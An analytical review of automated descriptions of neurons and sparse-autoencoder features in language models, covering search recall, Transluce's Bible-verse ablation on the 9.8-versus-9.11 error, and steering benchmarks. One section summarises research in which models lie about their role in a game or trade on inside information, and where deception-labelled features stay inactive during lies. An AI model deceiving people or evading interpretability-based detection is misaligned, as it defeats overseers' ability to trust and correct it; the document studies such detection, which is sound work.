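*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents one way to write several descriptions of a neuron. GPT-4o first writes long explanations of the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". The method groups similar conditions by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, using simulation scores as feedback.

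The method found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.2 to 2.5 in small Gemma and Qwen models. The rewriting raised the average simulation score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.33 to 0.39 in layer 10 of Llama. But this compares the method with and without the rewriting, so it doesn't show that several descriptions are better than one.

Liu and colleagues probably count too many meanings. In one of their examples, a Transluce-style description links a Llama neuron to US towns such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, usually in connection with a university. Their method gives the neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of a single idea. A search for "college towns" could find the neuron using either the single description or the three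 meanings, and a search for "cities in Japan" could wrongly return it because of the broadest meaning. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may respond to more things than most neurons do.

PRISM, the other method, uses embeddings to group the exemplars themselves, then describes each of the five groups. This table compares its descriptions with single descriptions from earlier methods, using the same score as before, for about 60 randomly chosen units per model:

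| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scores much higher than a single description, but the comparison favors PRISM because it gets five attempts instead of one. In GPT-2 XL, the best of five random descriptions taken from other neurons scored 0.65, slightly higher than the single descriptions written for the neurons being tested.

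For search, the average score is more informative than the best score, because a query can match any of the five descriptions. On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's five descriptions were on average as good as the single descriptions, so searching all five should improve recall without making each match less reliable. On Llama, the average was hardly above chance, so searching all five would probably find more relevant units but also many irrelevant ones.

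The low scores for SAE features may partly come from the test, which averages a unit's activation over texts of up to 512 tokens. A feature that is strongly active on just one or two words therefore gets a low average.

PRISM is also slow, taking about nine minutes per unit on one GPU. Describing the positive activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take that GPU almost eight years. A large cluster could do it in days, but Transluce's approach would probably cost less, at under five cents per neuron.

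Neither study tested retrieval. A test would need a set of concepts and, for each one, a list of relevant units made without using the descriptions. It would then compare the recall of the two kinds of database at the same k. It is reasonable to expect several descriptions to help with neurons, but the size of the gain is unknown.

### Concepts that descriptions rarely name

Feldhus and Kopf ask whether explainers favour simple concepts, such as city names, and overlook abstract or relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement. If so, descriptions would least often name the concepts that are hardest to find by other means.

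A search for "lying" may miss a feature that is active when a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a social deduction game in which lying about their role was the easiest way to win. The researchers then checked a Gemma model's SAE features with descriptions related to dishonesty. Four of these, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", were inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, and a search for "lying" would probably rank it below the other four.

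In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. They ranked SAE features by the difference in average activation between cases where the model made the trade and those where it refused. The top features included "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", the second of which nobody would type when searching for features related to dishonesty.

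That doesn't prove that a search for dishonesty would miss a relevant unit. The feature may have responded to the format of the order, since an order to buy shares includes a quantity and a refusal usually doesn't. The responses also came from a 70-billion-parameter model, while the features with descriptions belonged to an 8-billion-parameter one. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The game is better evidence because features with matching descriptions stayed inactive during obvious lies, but it doesn't show which other features, if any, a better search should have returned.

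### Named units that rank too low

A search can miss a unit whose description names the concept if the unit ranks below the cutoff. Transluce ran a pattern search for biblical words over its database of about 917,000 descriptions, and 3,990 matched. Monitor's default search for weakening a concept selects 500 neurons. If all 3,990 matches were relevant, that search could find at most 500 of them, or about 12.5%.

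This limit accounts only for ranking. If descriptions named the concept for 60% of the relevant units, as in the invented example, overall recall couldn't exceed 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075.

The pattern search also returns some irrelevant units and misses some relevant ones, so 3,990 isn't the true number of relevant units. A pattern that includes the names of biblical books could match the ordinary words "job", "mark" or "numbers". It would miss a description like "sermons and hymns", as well as any unit recognisable only by its effect on the output.

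The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact count. If half the matches were false and the pattern missed another 1,000 relevant units, there would be 2,995 relevant units, and the default search could find at most about 17% of them. It could find half of the relevant units only if there were no more than 1,000.

Five hundred Bible neurons are more than enough for seeing what a few of them look like, but removing the concept from the model's processing, or showing that nothing in the model represents it, also requires the units that the search missed.

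Raising k to 4,000 would remove this limit, but it would also bring in more irrelevant units, and few people would read 4,000 descriptions. One could also run several narrower searches, such as "psalms", "the Gospels" and "chapter and verse numbers", and merge the results. This can find units whose descriptions mention one part of the subject and so rank low for "bible verses", but it would still miss units whose descriptions don't mention the subject at all.

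### Why recall is rarely reported

Measuring recall requires a list of the relevant units that was made without using the descriptions. If the list comes from a pattern search over the descriptions, every unit on it has a matching description, so the descriptions appear to identify every relevant unit.

Comparing two searches gives an estimate of how many relevant units there are, but the estimate is probably too low. Suppose a pattern search finds 400 relevant units, an embedding search finds 300, and 200 are in both. The embedding search found half of the pattern search's units. If the two searches were independent, this would suggest that it finds half of all relevant units, so the total would be about 600. But both searches use the same descriptions, and both are likely to miss a unit with a bad description, so the true number is probably higher.

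Checking a random sample of units would avoid this bias, but relevant units are rare. If 3,990 of 917,000 are relevant, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four. Finding 100 relevant units, still a small number for estimating a percentage, would require examining about 23,000.

The alternative is to run the model on texts about the concept and record which units are active, as a later section describes, but the result depends on the texts chosen. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds to its concept, because unbiased texts about a concept are hard to generate. For example, if the concept is Bible verses and the texts come only from modern English translations, this method could miss a unit that responds to the language of the King James Version.

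Feldhus and Kopf call for a benchmark of units with agreed "gold" descriptions, so that researchers can compare methods on the same units. Researchers could also use it to check how often an automatic description leaves out something that the agreed one includes. They could use it to estimate the recall of a search over a whole database only if its units were a representative sample and the agreed descriptions covered everything each unit responds to, including inputs that activate it only weakly.

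## Switching off a retrieved set: the experiment on 9.8 and 9.11

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. *Monitor*, Transluce's write-up of its interface (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), reports an early test that used this error to check whether neurons retrieved by their descriptions affect what a model does. The team searched the database for a concept, switched off the neurons that the search returned, and counted how often the model then compared decimals correctly.

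### Why Bible verses?

For this question, Monitor showed neurons described as being about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Either group could plausibly cause the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8. A model that treated the numbers as verses or dates might therefore call 9.11 bigger.

Monitor groups similar neurons so users don't have to read hundreds of descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which uses Transluce's system to study moral questions, explains how the grouping works. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, and a clustering program groups the short versions by the similarity of their embeddings. GPT-4o-mini then writes a title for each group, but the process doesn't test that title against the neurons' activations. A group titled "Bible verses" is therefore a reason to run an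 experiment, but it doesn't show that the model was treating the numbers as verses.

### How Monitor clamps a neuron

Monitor fixes each retrieved neuron at a multiple of a reference value:

new activation = strength × reference activation

The reference activation is a very strong one for that neuron, either positive or negative depending on which description matched the query. A strength of 0 switches the neuron off, and a strength of 1 holds it near its normal extreme in that direction, whatever the text. For example, if a neuron's strongest positive activations are around 4 and its strongest negative ones are around −3, a strength of 0.5 would make Monitor fix it at 2 if the positive description matched and at −1.5 if the negative one did.

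Clamping a neuron with the wrong sign would strengthen the wrong concept. For example, the neuron from the first section is positive on the East Coast and negative on the Pacific Northwest. A user who wanted more about the East Coast but clamped this neuron to −3 would push the model towards Pacific Northwest places such as Portland.

Switching off a neuron fixes its activation at zero, whichever polarity was retrieved. This removes both its positive and its negative activations, so switching off a neuron found by searching for "bible verses" can also remove the response covered by its other description, and that response could be the one that affected the comparison.

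Setting units to zero is a reasonable way to switch them off in Llama. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared this method with setting units to their average activation. For most models, including a Llama model, the two methods' effects on accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher, because the average activations were close to zero.

### Results

Meng and colleagues gave the model 1,280 comparisons and switched off 500 neurons at a time, the default number in Monitor. As controls, they switched off random neurons and neurons retrieved for unrelated search terms.

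| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 55% |
| random neurons | 54–57% |
| "bible verses" | 76% |
| several concepts combined | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

The model started out barely better than chance, with an error rate of 45% when guessing would give 50%. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons lowered the error rate to 24%, or about 270 more correct answers across the 1,280 comparisons.

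The 21-point improvement is far too large to be a sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy of 55% on 1,280 comparisons is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1280), or about 1.4 percentage points, though the true figure is probably somewhat larger because similar comparisons tend to succeed or fail together. The difference between the two figures for the combined set matters only for judging what the extra concepts added. They added almost nothing if the accuracy was 77%, and may have helped slightly if it was 79%.

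The random sets rule out the possibility that disturbing any 500 neurons helps. The unrelated search terms test whether switching off any group of neurons with a common subject would help. Meng and colleagues found no effect when they switched off the neurons for some concepts, so the choice of concept matters.

### Which of the 500 neurons matter?

The experiment shows that the set affects the task, but a few of its neurons could be responsible for the whole effect. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that setting just these to zero cuts the model's accuracy at addition from 94.6% to 23.6%. If 28 of the Bible-verse neurons accounted for the whole improvement, the search's precision by effect would be 28/500, or about 0.06. Some of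 the other 472 might even have been helping the model compare numbers, and the larger gain from switching off the 28 would have hidden the harm from losing them.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) switched off 4,157 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that are more active on texts with more of a story. They state that their causal claims apply only to the set as a whole. Testing each neuron separately would have taken too much compute.

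Testing the 500 neurons individually would be feasible, since switching off each one for all 1,280 comparisons takes 640,000 short runs of a fairly small model. This would miss neurons that compensate for one another, so it would be worth also switching off many random halves of the set and checking which neurons were in the halves whose removal helped most.

The experiment also doesn't show that the search found every relevant neuron, since most of the neurons with biblical descriptions stayed on. The remaining 24% of errors could come from those neurons, from neurons with quite different descriptions, or from something that switching off neurons can't fix. Repeating the test with larger sets would help tell these explanations apart.

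### Why did it help?

The abstract of a 2024 talk by Steinhardt, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, lists this error among the puzzling behaviours that Monitor helped people understand. How much Monitor explains here depends on whether "Bible verses" describes the cause of the error. There are at least three possibilities.

The obvious one is that the model partly treats the decimals as verses, and the retrieved neurons are how it does so.

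Meng and colleagues also suggest that the neurons may simply add irrelevant activity, and that reducing it may let the model make better use of its information about the numbers. On this account, it doesn't matter that the activity is about the Bible.

Some evidence suggests that Llama can encode more information about numbers than it uses in its answers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 55% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on its internal activations was right 95% of the time. But this doesn't show that distraction causes the gap. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, so these tests evidently didn't trigger the mistake with 9.11.

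Meng and colleagues' other explanation is that the neurons have several roles. Like the invented colon neuron, the neurons described as "Bible verses" could also respond to other numbers with a separator between them, including decimals. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found neurons with several roles in this model family. Nearly all the layer-18 neurons that matter for calculations with cyclic concepts, such as hours, are also among the 28 addition neurons.

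*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the way models split numbers into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it compares 11 with 9 and wrongly picks 9.11 as the larger number. This can't fully explain the error in Llama, because switching off neurons corrects many of the answers without changing the tokens. But it fits well with the idea of several roles. Neurons that treat the digits after the point as a whole number would be useful for verses, dates and software versions, and would cause this error with decimals.

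McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with naming in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They found 26 SAE features of Llama-3.3-70B that differed in activity between on-topic and off-topic answers. When they clamped these features to zero and steered the model off topic, it stopped and corrected itself in 5.5% of answers, down from 7.4%. Switching off random features did not reduce self-correction. They originally called the features "off-topic detectors", but dropped the name after feedback from reviewers. The automatic labels were unreliable, and about half of the features were more active on on-topic text. They now claim only that switching off the set reduces self-correction.

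There is good evidence that switching off these 500 neurons makes Llama better at comparing decimals, but much weaker evidence that Llama confuses decimals with Bible verses.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

All three explanations predict an improvement on 9.8 and 9.11, but they differ on other questions:

| Question | If the model treats decimals as verses | If the neurons only distract | If they treat the digits after the point as a whole number |
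|---|---|---|---|
| Is 9.11 bigger than 9.8? | better | better | better |
| Is 9.8 bigger than 9.3? | no change | better | no change |
| Does verse 9:11 come after 9:8? | worse | no change or better | worse |
| Is version 3.11 newer than 3.8? | no change | no change or better | worse |

The second question is useful because verses and decimals have the same order in it, so confusing the two doesn't lead to a wrong answer. But it is useful only if the model already gets some such pairs wrong. In the last question, treating the digits after the point as a whole number gives the right answer, so a model that can no longer do this should do worse.

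The random control also needs improving. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that switching off an SAE feature that is already inactive changes the output by exactly zero. Neurons are rarely at exactly zero, but many are close to it on any given text, and switching those off does almost nothing. Meng and colleagues, however, noticed some of the Bible-verse neurons because of their part in this question. The retrieved set may therefore differ from the random sets in how active its neurons are, as well as in their descriptions.

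A fairer control would pair each retrieved neuron with one from the same layer that is about as active on the same comparisons but has an unrelated description. Distraction would be the best explanation if switching off the matched neurons helped as much as switching off the Bible-verse neurons, and much less likely if it didn't.

Other researchers have used controls of this kind. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied SAE features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. Switching these off made the model's answer much less probable. Switching off other features active on the same question had almost no effect, even when the total size of the change was the same. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of neurons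 tied to particular languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same relative amount produced only about 1% of the effect.

To test the search itself, one could shuffle the descriptions among neurons that are in the same layer and similarly active on the comparisons, then search for "bible verses" again. The search would return 500 neurons whose biblical descriptions belong to other neurons. If switching these off worked as well as switching off the original set, the original descriptions would have contributed nothing beyond picking out neurons with the right level of activity.

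*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) similarly matches features from separately trained SAEs for image models and tests whether switching off a feature has the same effect as switching off its match. Depending on the setting, 54, 230 or 356 of 512 matched pairs passed this test. When the researchers kept the same SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

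A set of neurons may not be specific to its task even if switching it off does clearly more damage than switching off random neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the parts of several models that mattered most for each of six tasks. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, switching off a task's own set usually did more damage than switching off a random set of the same size and type. But with one of their two selection methods, switching off another task's set did nearly as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

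Sets of individual neurons were much more specific. However, of the neurons that mattered for a typical example of a task, only about 4% mattered for at least half of the task's examples. Different decimal comparisons may also depend on different neurons, so it would be worth checking whether the same members of the Bible-verse set matter for 9.8 and 9.11 as for other pairs, such as 4.7 and 4.12.

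The result may also be overfitted. The idea of searching for Bible verses came from examining the same kind of error that the experiment then measured, and the best of several search terms tends to look better than it is. A 21-point gain is too large for this to explain by itself, but the set could still work only for these numbers or this wording. Choosing the search terms and the number of neurons on one group of comparisons, then trying them on new numbers and prompts, would test this. Liu, Joshi and colleagues did this with their storytelling neurons, which they selected using one set of texts and tested on another.

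### Follow-ups

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) is the closest follow-up. It studied the same error in the same model but didn't repeat the 500-neuron test. It found that the error depended on the prompt. Llama almost always got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong in its normal chat format, but always got them right when the question simply ended with "Answer:". The benefit of switching off the Bible-verse neurons could therefore also depend on the prompt, since there is no error to fix when the model already answers correctly.

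Sandoval used Monitor's code to look for neurons that were active on "9.11", and selected eight that were more active in the failing format than in the working one. Moving their activations towards their values in the working format never fixed the answer. This doesn't contradict Transluce's result, because eight neurons chosen by activity are very different from 500 chosen by description. Copying layer 10's attention patterns from the working format did fix the answer. This suggests that how the model moves information between tokens also matters, and a database of MLP neurons doesn't cover that.

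There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. The paper contradicts itself on prompts of the form "Q: … A:", which always fail according to the main text but always succeed according to an appendix. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but set the model to always choose its most likely token, so the repetitions add little. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the repair worked for one of those two.

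A reader of Transluce's launch announcement reported fixing a different mistake in a similar way. Llama answered zero when asked how many r's are in "berry". Monitor showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two. The reader gave only one example and no controls, so the result could be due to chance.

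## Whether a matching description predicts an effect on the output

Most descriptions summarise the texts that activate a unit, but a unit that responds to a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. This matters because people often search for a unit in order to change what the model writes. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for the Qwen models, treats automatic descriptions as a quick way to find features for steering.

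### Detecting a concept and producing it

Every unit has two sets of weights. One determines how active the unit is on a token. The other is a fixed pattern that the unit adds to the token's list of numbers, in proportion to its activation. For an SAE feature, this pattern is the direction d. The two sets can concern quite different things, and a description based on exemplars covers only the first.

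A unit's effect on the output can differ from what it responds to because a language model has to predict the next token, not repeat the current one. A unit that responds to "contact" may be more useful if it makes "lenses" more likely than if it makes "contact" more likely. Later layers can also change or cancel the unit's contribution before the model produces any output.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active on texts about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who found this feature by searching for "business competition" and strengthened it would get unwanted text about war, and a search for "war" might miss the feature.

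### Input and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov) measures the two roles separately. The first step uses the *logit lens*, which takes the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary and applies it to a feature's direction. The scores show which tokens the feature would promote if its direction skipped the later layers. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list, L, that represents the feature.

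The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list:

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

T holds the most active tokens from 20 to 100 excerpts. If T has 50 tokens and 40 of them are in L, the input score is 0.8.

For the *output score*, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and greatly strengthen the feature. They then find the token in L that the model ranks highest as its next token. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

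P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature strengthened − P without

Gemma 2, the model family in this study, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 10,000th keeps 96% of its probability in this formula. The output score is therefore almost entirely the rise in a single token's probability. This means it takes little computation, but it can miss effects that don't appear in the next token, such as a change in how an argument is organised.

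Neither score uses the feature's description, so a high output score means only that strengthening the feature produces the tokens its direction predicts.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in between both scores were low. The feature for the word "primary" from the first section, in layer 8, has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it by the right amount makes the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

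Few features had both a high input score and a high output score, although the paper shows this only in a scatter plot and doesn't give a percentage. Those that did often promoted the word that usually comes after the one they respond to. The feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over, and one for "mission" made it write "statement". So even a feature that detects a concept and has a high output score may not make the model write about that concept.

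Removing features with low output scores improved steering. The researchers counted how many tokens from L appeared in short continuations of 50 prompts. The average was 0.5–0.6 with all features and 1.1–1.4 with only those scoring at least 0.9. Removing random features made no difference. Using later layers gave about 0.8, so a user who can't compute output scores could get part of the benefit by choosing a late layer. But this test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

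### AxBench: features chosen by their labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in which the target was a written concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept was Neuronpedia's label for an SAE feature, usually written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini, and they tested the feature with that label.

AxBench has no search step. It is like a search in which the user types a feature's exact description and gets back that feature. Because the match is perfect, any failure must come from the description, the feature or how the researchers used the feature.

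One part of the benchmark tests detection. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contain each concept, along with difficult counterexamples that use related words in another sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

The other part tests steering. The model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A judge model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

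score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the other two criteria scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An answer with 0 points on any of the three scores 0, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat the concept's name. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

These are the averages over the four layers:

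| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

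*Difference in means*, about the simplest way to find a direction for a concept, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat the labelled features on both detection and steering, though on steering it won for only 59% of the concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection.

Someone who just wants text about a concept can prompt the model, but prompting's high score is little evidence about descriptions. The two rows for SAE features are more informative. Poor labels could explain why the labelled features steer badly, since those features also detect their concepts badly. So Wu and colleagues also used 144 example texts per concept to find the feature that detected it best. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Similarly, the linear classifier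 was nearly the best method for detection but the worst in the table for steering.

Wu and colleagues blame at least part of the SAEs' poor performance on the labels, which often describe individual tokens rather than more abstract concepts. SAEs could score higher on a benchmark built from better descriptions.

### Can careful selection rescue the features?

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1. They got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. They base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on these results.

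Much of that improvement did not come from the filter. Their own unfiltered runs scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31, and they attribute these higher scores to different instructions or an unstable judge. Relative to these runs, the filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and only 21% in layer 31. The filter also discards concepts whose features have low output scores, while the other methods in AxBench had to handle every concept. Someone using the filter for search therefore gains precision but loses recall, as they would by discarding features with bad descriptions.

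Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange posts. They ran posts from 11 forums, on subjects such as cooking and sports, through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the share of tokens on which each feature was active. A feature received the label "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few tokens in other posts. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, applied a weak filter for output score and kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

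On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Surprisingly, removing the output-score filter changed the results only a little. Without the filter, the method relies entirely on what activates a feature, yet the labels still predicted what the feature would make the model write.

This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. The results probably differ because AxBench needed a feature for every concept, even those for which the SAE may have no good one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 clearest matches and drop the rest. Their tags are also mostly subjects that people write whole posts about. A feature for baseball is active throughout a post about baseball, so the words it responds to and the words that come next are largely about the same thing, which isn't true of a feature for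 the word "primary".

The method was tuned on steering results, but only those for layer 32 and seven of the forums. The other layer and the remaining four forums, which were not used for tuning, gave broadly similar results. So a description based on activity can predict an effect when the evidence for it is strong and the concept is a broad subject. These results do not show that a typical database entry would do the same.

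Choosing features by activity can also miss some that would steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares features with the direction of a classifier trained to recognise a concept. Most of the features closest to this direction ranked high by activity, but several ranked low. The paper attributes the low rankings to feature splitting, where a concept is divided among several features and one is much more active than the others.

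### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better-described features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models and gave each SAE two scores. The interpretability score is how often a judge model can tell from a feature's description which texts activate the feature. The steering score is AxBench's, averaged over 100 of the SAE's features.

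Across all pairs of SAEs, Kendall's τ between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE steers better minus the share in which it steers worse, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The relationship was strongest among SAEs that use few features at a time (0.54 for the sparsest group) and disappeared among those that use many, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that the number of active features made little difference to their own steering results.

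These figures are for whole SAEs. Someone choosing between search results wants to know whether a feature with a better description steers better than others in the same SAE, and the figures don't show that. Paulo and colleagues compared individual features, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* cites their work as finding a weak negative correlation between scores for activity and scores for effect.

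Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to select features, which they call Δ Token Confidence. It measures how much strengthening a feature changes the probabilities of the model's k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

They calculate C with and without the feature strengthened, and select the features with the largest change in either direction. These are the average steering scores:

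| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply an improvement of between 13% and 41%. The researchers may have calculated the percentage gain for each SAE and then averaged those gains. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which probably makes the scores too high.

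The measure finds features that change the output a lot, regardless of what the change is about. A feature that makes the model certain to write a semicolon would rank high, whatever its description. Researchers can therefore use the measure to remove search results that don't affect the output, but not to confirm that the remaining ones match the query.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability stops mattering after selecting features with strong effects, because the correlation falls to −0.07. But that figure is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not the steering score itself. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could vanish even if interpretable SAEs still steered best after selection.

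### Features described as AI disclaimers

Steering a feature can have a clear effect that the feature's description doesn't mention, and that effect can depend on the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for such effects by testing features at several strengths, alone and in groups.

One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was most active on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they called it "AI self-disclaimer". They added its direction to the model's internal state in different amounts and asked questions such as "Are you sentient?":

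| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The internal state has an average length of about 1,577, so adding 500 is a change of roughly a third of that length. The label correctly predicts the fall on the left, since weakening a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, but it also predicts a rise on the right, where they fell instead. At +500, the model often answered in a contemplative voice, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought".

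Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The new voice could therefore partly reflect the model starting to break down. A common check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and repeated words or characters, flagged none of these answers.

A feature of Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. When the researchers subtracted 200 times its direction, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. About 89% of the answers passed the stricter check. The fall in disclaimers fits the label, but the label gives no reason to expect the change in voice.

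Two features are too few to show how common such changes are. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no further clear case, but it had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. The researchers also based their labels on the model's answers to their own prompts. A description written from a large body of text might have mentioned the second style.

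### Three features that matter together

The same study tested three Qwen features whose labels concern philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of these features' directions, scaled by 500, did not stop the model from writing a recipe for tomato soup or explaining how to change a tyre. Subtracting all three at once sometimes produced a recipe with the usual headings but meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

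Part of the reason is simply that three changes add up to a larger change. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, and their sum has a length of 1.91, so subtracting 500 of each amounts to a change of about 955. The fair comparison is with a single direction at a strength of about 1,000:

| What the researchers subtracted | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|
| the three features together | 7 of 72 |
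| the philosophy feature alone, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 |
| random directions, with a similar total change | 6 of 2,400 |
| five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The codes are much more common with these three features than with random directions. The comparison with the single feature is less certain because it rests on eight cases in total. The other sets of three features also damaged the output a lot, but in a different way, with between 8% and 54% of answers failing the check for broken text, compared with 4% for the original three.

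The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave weaker support for a joint effect. At the same strength per feature, subtracting three features broke 21% of the answers to practical questions, while subtracting one broke none. Subtracting more of the single feature, to match the total change from subtracting three, broke 12.5%. With only 24 answers in each group, the difference between 21% and 12.5% could be due to chance. Subtracting random directions of the same size broke none of 120 answers, so the choice of direction does matter.

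Nothing in the three labels suggests a connection with recipes or tyres, and testing each feature separately would also have missed the damage. A set of neurons or features found by search, such as the 500 neurons that Transluce switched off, can likewise affect tasks that none of its descriptions mention, so the set needs to be tested as a whole and on unrelated tasks.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

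Since the usual descriptions leave out a unit's effect, one remedy is to write descriptions from the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to do this:

- *VocabProj* uses the logit lens to find the 50 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. An explainer model then describes what they have in common.
- *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 short random texts with and without the feature strengthened. The explainer then describes the tokens whose scores changed most.

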